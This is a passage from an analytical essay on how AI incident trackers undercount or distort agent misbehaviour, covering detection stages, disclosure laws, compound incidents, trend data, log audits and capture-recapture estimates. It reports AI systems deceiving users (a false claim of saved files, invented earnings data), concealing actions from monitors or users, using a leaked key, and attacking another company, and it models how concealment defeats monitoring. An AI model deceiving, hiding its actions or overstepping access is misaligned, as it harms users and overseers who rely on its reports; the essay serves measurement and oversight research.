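Losses at these stages compound. If half the incidents reaching each stage passed it, only one in 64 would reach the tracker. If users became more willing to share their experiences, so that three quarters passed the disclosure stage instead of half, the tracker's total would rise by 50% even if agents behaved no differently.

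Detection is incomplete even inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's monitor, which was checking 20% of samples, took six weeks to catch the concealment instructions in GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries. A monitor with that coverage misses a one-off event 80% of the time, but it has an 89% chance of checking at least one of ten similar events (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The behaviour kept recurring, so low coverage was probably not the only reason for the delay.

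Incidents also go uncounted when someone has the evidence but doesn't recognise it. Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of the four known incidents in which its models had reached real systems. That 75% detection rate may be too high, because it can't include incidents that every scan has missed.

Some incidents leave no lasting record. AI companies let certain business customers opt out of having their conversations stored, and people who run a model on their own computer may keep no logs. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, Claude falsely claimed to have saved a user's files. It had kept them only in its context, and they were lost when the context was summarised.

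Developers at companies often can't publish transcripts because of confidentiality rules, and the companies may need a long time to decide what happened. Axios reported that tens of thousands of episodes were under review, and nobody can count those episodes until the reviews finish.

By the spring of 2026, 123 named contributors had made 84% of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. Most contributors submit cases they happen to read about, so the database's contents depend partly on what a few people read. The OECD's monitor has no such contributors, but it processes news in four-day windows and can count one event as several when later articles appear. Trackers can therefore overcount the incidents they record and still miss most of the others.

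Finally, each tracker excludes some of what it finds. The AI Incident Database generally leaves out errors that stay inside testing, and the Observatory leaves out experiments. Atherton counted 148 new incidents of every kind in the database over three months of 2026, fewer than half as many as the Observatory recorded in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database included only a small fraction of the incidents they had identified.

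Incidents that pass all six stages are not typical. According to the framework, a chatbot's shocking answer to an American user is likely to be recorded if it goes viral and the company responds. A credit-scoring system that slowly disadvantages people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be recorded, even if it harms many more people.

### What disclosure rules select for

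Incident-reporting laws for companies could reduce the number of unrecorded incidents somewhat, but current laws apply mainly to severe harm. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, while providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Nobody is required to combine or publish the two sets of reports.

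California's law covers only a handful of developers, as will New York's from 2027. California counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if the deception subverts the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Neither law requires public disclosure of incidents.

Severity thresholds for reporting can hide less serious failures when they occur alone. A company might have to report an agent that shut down a power grid and then falsified the logs, and the report would probably mention both failures. The company would not have to report an agent that only falsified logs. Regulators would then see falsification mostly alongside disasters, and could wrongly conclude that it rarely happens on its own.

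OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment, published in September 2026, covers smaller incidents. One of its first six reports described the model that used a leaked key and invented earnings data, with no reported damage. But OpenAI runs the monitoring, decides what counts as misalignment and writes the reports, so they will be biased towards behaviour it already knows how to look for. If OpenAI improves its monitors, it may publish more reports even while its models are improving, and a tracker that relies on those reports will show a rise in incidents.

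Security researchers have dealt with unrecorded incidents for years. Kumar and colleagues point to a public database of data breaches whose maintainers warn that disclosure laws skew its contents. For example, if the law required only hospitals to report breaches, hospitals could look less secure than factories.

### Why compound incidents are easier to notice

An incident with three failures gives people three chances to notice something wrong. Suppose that each failure has a 10% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, and that noticing one is enough to get the incident recorded. An incident with *k* failures is then recorded with probability

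1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵏ

which is 10% for one failure and 27.1% for three. Now suppose that agents cause 1,000 incidents, of which 900 have a single failure and 100 have three.

| | Actual | Recorded | Recorded total divided by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-failure incidents | 900 | 90 | 900 |
| Incidents with three failures | 100 | 27 | 271 |
| All incidents | 1,000 | 117 | 1,171 |
| Share that are compound | 10% | 23% | 23% |

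The tracker makes compound incidents look more than twice as common as they are. Anyone who divided the recorded total by the 10% figure would also overestimate the number of incidents by 17%.

A tracker that lists every failure in an incident can correct both errors. Its editors divide the number of recorded incidents in each group by that group's chance of being recorded, so 90 / 0.1 gives 900 and 27.1 / 0.271 gives 100. The editors of a tracker that keeps only the worst failure can't do this, because their records don't show which of the 117 incidents had three failures.

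The size of the error depends on how much gets noticed:

| Chance of noticing each failure | Recorded incidents | Share that are compound | Overestimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 117 | 23% | 17% |
| 50% | 538 | 16% | 7.5% |

With so few recorded incidents, chance alone could move even the corrected figure of 1,000 by about 180 in either direction, which is as large as the error being corrected. The correction is more useful for the share of compound incidents, where the error is much larger relative to the true figure.

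The calculation relies on four assumptions, all of them doubtful:

1. **Every failure is equally noticeable.** In reality, a missing database is much easier to spot than a few invented numbers in a report.
2. **The chances are independent.** A careful user may notice all three failures, and a careless one none.
3. **Finding one failure reveals the others.** This requires someone to investigate.
4. **Someone knows the 10% figure.** No public tracker has measured it.

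The third assumption matters most. If editors record only the failures that somebody noticed, about 24 of the 27 recorded triple incidents will appear to have one failure each, and the tracker will show a compound share of 2.4% when the true share is 10%. The same chance of noticing a failure can make compound incidents look far too common or far too rare, depending on whether anyone investigates after the first discovery. Trackers that rely on a single screenshot are more likely to make them look too rare.

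In that situation, the number of failures is easier to estimate than the number of incidents. The 1,000 incidents contain 1,200 failures, and people notice 120 of them. Dividing 120 by the detection rate of 0.1 gives the correct total.

### When an agent hides what it did

Concealment can reverse the effect, because it makes other failures harder to notice. Suppose that in each of the 100 triple incidents, the third failure is a cover-up that reduces the chance of noticing each failure, including the cover-up, from 10% to 2%. The chance of recording such an incident drops to 5.9%, below the 10% for an incident with one failure. The tracker records about 96 incidents, of which 6% are compound, and dividing by 0.1 gives an estimate of 959 incidents instead of the true 1,000.

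In this example, if the cover-up leaves each failure with more than about a 3.5% chance of being noticed, the incident is still easier to notice than a single failure, because there are three things to find. If the cover-up lowers the chance below that, the incident is harder to notice.

Listing every failure doesn't fully solve this problem. An editor could give more weight to incidents that involve concealment, but would have to know how well concealment usually works, and only failed concealment can be studied. If agents became better at hiding their mistakes, a tracker might record fewer lies and fewer incidents, which would look like progress.

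An AI's lie may stop a user from noticing a deletion, but a user who discovers both has much more reason to post about them. A compound incident also has more than one way to reach the Observatory's scoring threshold, because a post can qualify by showing misalignment, covertness or both. The recorded share of compound incidents could therefore be too low because of concealment or too high because of publicity. The published data don't show which effect is larger.

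### The Observatory's trend

The Loss of Control Observatory has the best-known evidence that agent misbehaviour is increasing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise that was far too large to be due to chance. Posts that passed their first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold.

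The share of screened posts with convincing evidence tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, so a general rise in complaints can't fully explain the increase. Agents may have misbehaved more often, but a change in what people post might account for all of it. Users may have learned to attach better screenshots, or moved from chatbots to coding agents whose logs make misbehaviour easier to show.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the rise: more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting, and a greater tendency to misbehave. Several major agent products came out during the study, including OpenClaw in November 2025 and new versions of Claude and OpenAI's Codex in February 2026, so wider use seems likely to explain much of the rise.

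The explanations can also combine. If people used agents 2.5 times as much, agents misbehaved 1.4 times as often and users reported 1.4 times as large a share of incidents, the number of reported incidents would rise 4.9-fold (2.5 × 1.4 × 1.4). Many other combinations would give the same result, including some in which agents misbehaved less often.

Later figures make the trend less simple. Press reports in August concentrated on the near-doubling from June to July, but the daily rates show that June was unusually low:

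| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July's rate was almost the same as in February and March. Sina compares the record, set in the 30 days to 7 August, with an earlier peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March. That is a rise of about 8% in five months, assuming the Observatory's methods stayed the same. It is therefore accurate to say either that incidents almost doubled in a month or that they were slightly above their March level.

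The drop between March and June is hard to explain by lower use alone, because people had no obvious reason to use agents half as much. Agents might have improved and then become worse again, but changes in public attention seem at least as likely. News of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face also came out that summer, and it could have made users more willing to post about their own agents in July.

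The Observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) adds that most of the year's cases came from software developers, and that the Observatory thinks it is undercounting. It probably is, but the undercount would distort the trend only if it changed over time.

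Eastern Eye also reports that a growing proportion of incidents fall into the higher severity grades because of the degree of deception or misalignment involved. This is some evidence that better reporting isn't the only cause of the rise in recorded incidents. In the detection model above, as people notice more, the share of recorded incidents with several failures falls, because a larger proportion of single failures get recorded than before, relative to compound ones. If the higher grades partly reflect incidents with several failures, a rise in both the total and the severe share would need another explanation, such as a real change in behaviour or a growing taste for dramatic stories.

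Many more people posted convincing evidence of misbehaving agents in early 2026 than in late 2025, and the number was similar in the summer. Whether a given run became more likely to go wrong is still unknown.

### The missing denominator

Working out how often models misbehave requires knowing how many runs there were. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how prone models are to scheming without the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. AI companies have much of this information and rarely publish it.

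The pragmatic framework suggests starting with a precise question, such as "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" For agents, the question might be "Among runs in which a coding agent can change a live database, in how many does it delete data without permission each month?" Specifying the opportunity for harm matters because the total number of chatbot conversations would be a poor denominator for deleted databases.

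The paper tests this approach on conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers combined this figure with user numbers and OpenAI's tests of how well its models responded, then extended the results to other companies' chatbots in the United States.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
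|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor, after removing duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

Cases in the monitor tripled, while the estimated chance of a bad response fell by almost half. The monitor's cases involved physical harm, such as suicide, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. But the example shows that the count can rise while the rate falls, even when total harm is also rising.

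These estimates are rough, and much of the calculation assumes that other companies' users and chatbots resemble OpenAI's. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures, they found only a 59% chance that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling, a 10% chance that both were rising, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive.

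NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Staff merge reports of the same event, much as AI trackers do. But NASA has long warned that the reports can't be used to measure how often such events happen or to establish a reliable trend. Kumar and colleagues note this warning and adopt the same rule for their registry. If 800 reports of a certain mistake remain after duplicates are merged, readers can conclude only that it happened at least about 800 times.

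This refusal does little harm in aviation, since officials can get the number of flights and accidents from other sources. They use the voluntary reports to find hazards. AI has no equivalent official figures, so people are more tempted to use incident reports to measure how often incidents happen.

The pragmatic framework is less strict than NASA's rule. It accepts estimated trends because a stable bias cancels out when two periods are compared. For instance, if a tracker records 2% of incidents in both years and its count doubles, the number of incidents has also doubled. That reasoning is sound, but few AI trackers can show that their bias is stable. In a single year, users switched to new products, news coverage grew and companies changed their disclosure rules. NASA's rule is safer until someone measures what share of incidents the trackers record.

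### Auditing logs

The closest counterpart to a victim survey would be an audit of runs drawn at random from a company's logs, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Auditors would look for every failure in each run. This avoids the biggest weakness of asking users, who can't report what they didn't notice. For example, if an agent deletes a folder and then claims it never existed, the user may not know the claim is false, but auditors can see the delete command in the log.

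Suppose a company has 10 million runs in a month, and auditors check 10,000 and find 20 with a failure. The estimated rate is 0.2%, or 20,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12,000 to 31,000. This estimate is much more informative than a count of complaints, because the auditors know how they chose the runs.

Rare failures are harder to estimate by sampling. If one run in 100,000 contains a serious deception, a random sample of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing none. Auditors can improve their chances by using a monitor to flag suspicious runs and sampling those more heavily. They must still check some unflagged runs, or they will measure only what the monitor can find.

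| | Runs | Checked | Failures found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary | 9.9 million | 5,000 | 1 | 1,980 |

In this example, the single failure among the ordinary runs represents almost 2,000 others, with a margin of error from about 50 to 11,000. The number of unrecorded incidents (the dark figure) is therefore the least certain part of the result, though the audit does show how uncertain it is.

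Auditors also miss some failures. To estimate how many, they could mix in runs with known failures and measure the share they catch. If they caught 80% of those, they would divide the number of real failures they found by 0.8. The 80% figure would overestimate their detection rate if real failures were better concealed than the planted ones.

Audits need the companies' cooperation, and they raise privacy problems because logs contain users' work and conversations. They also leave out models that people run on their own machines. OpenAI published its 0.15% figure from its own logs without revealing individual conversations, but outsiders had no independent sample to check it against. EU rules require providers of high-risk systems and the most powerful models to collect data after release, but don't specify how to analyse it. A random audit with a published failure list would be one way to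 meet that requirement.

### Estimating the total from overlapping trackers

Capture-recapture needs no access to company logs. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their lists. With two lists of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ and *m* cases on both, the estimated total is

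*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

Suppose tracker A has 200 incidents, tracker B has 150, and 30 appear in both. B contains 30 of A's 200 incidents, or 15%. If B also contains 15% of all incidents, the total is 150 / 0.15 = 1,000. The two trackers together list 320 different incidents, so the estimated dark figure is 680.

The method works only if appearing in one tracker doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Suppose instead that newspapers cover 400 of 1,000 incidents, and both trackers rely entirely on newspapers. A picks up 200 of the 400 and B picks up 150. If they choose independently, about 75 incidents will be in both, and the formula gives (200 × 150) / 75 = 400. That is the number of incidents the newspapers covered, so the estimate leaves out the other 600.

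AI incident trackers often share sources. According to the pragmatic framework, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping material. Some trackers also feed into others, as when the OECD monitor recorded news coverage of the Observatory's July figures. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source. They said they did not use these duplicates to estimate what they had missed, because the sources overlap and weren't randomly chosen.

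Trackers with completely different sources cause the opposite problem. The Observatory searches public posts on X, while many of METR's cases come from tests inside companies. Hardly any incident could appear in both, so the formula would give an enormous total only because the sources barely overlap.

Editors may also fail to match two records of the same compound incident when one tracker describes the deletion and another the invented data. If they missed 10 of the 30 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

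The other error occurs even with perfect matching. Compound incidents are easier to notice, so they are more likely to appear in both trackers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. In the earlier model with 900 single and 100 triple incidents, two independent trackers would each record about 117 incidents and share about 16, so the formula gives 839 instead of 1,000. If both trackers list every failure, their editors can apply the formula to single and triple incidents separately and get 900 and 100.

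Capture-recapture takes little effort and may be useful for a narrow question, such as how many publicly reported incidents the trackers have missed. Audits are much better for estimating how many incidents actually happened. A random audit also makes a good second list for capture-recapture. Its sample doesn't depend on what reached the news or X, so the assumption that the two lists are independent is much easier to defend.

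Suppose auditors find 50 incidents in a random sample of one company's logs, and 4 of them also appear in a tracker. The tracker then records about 8% of that company's incidents. If it lists 400 for the company, the true number is around 5,000, though with only four matches it could be from about 2,000 to 18,000. A larger audit would narrow the range, and repeating it each year would show whether the tracker's share had changed.
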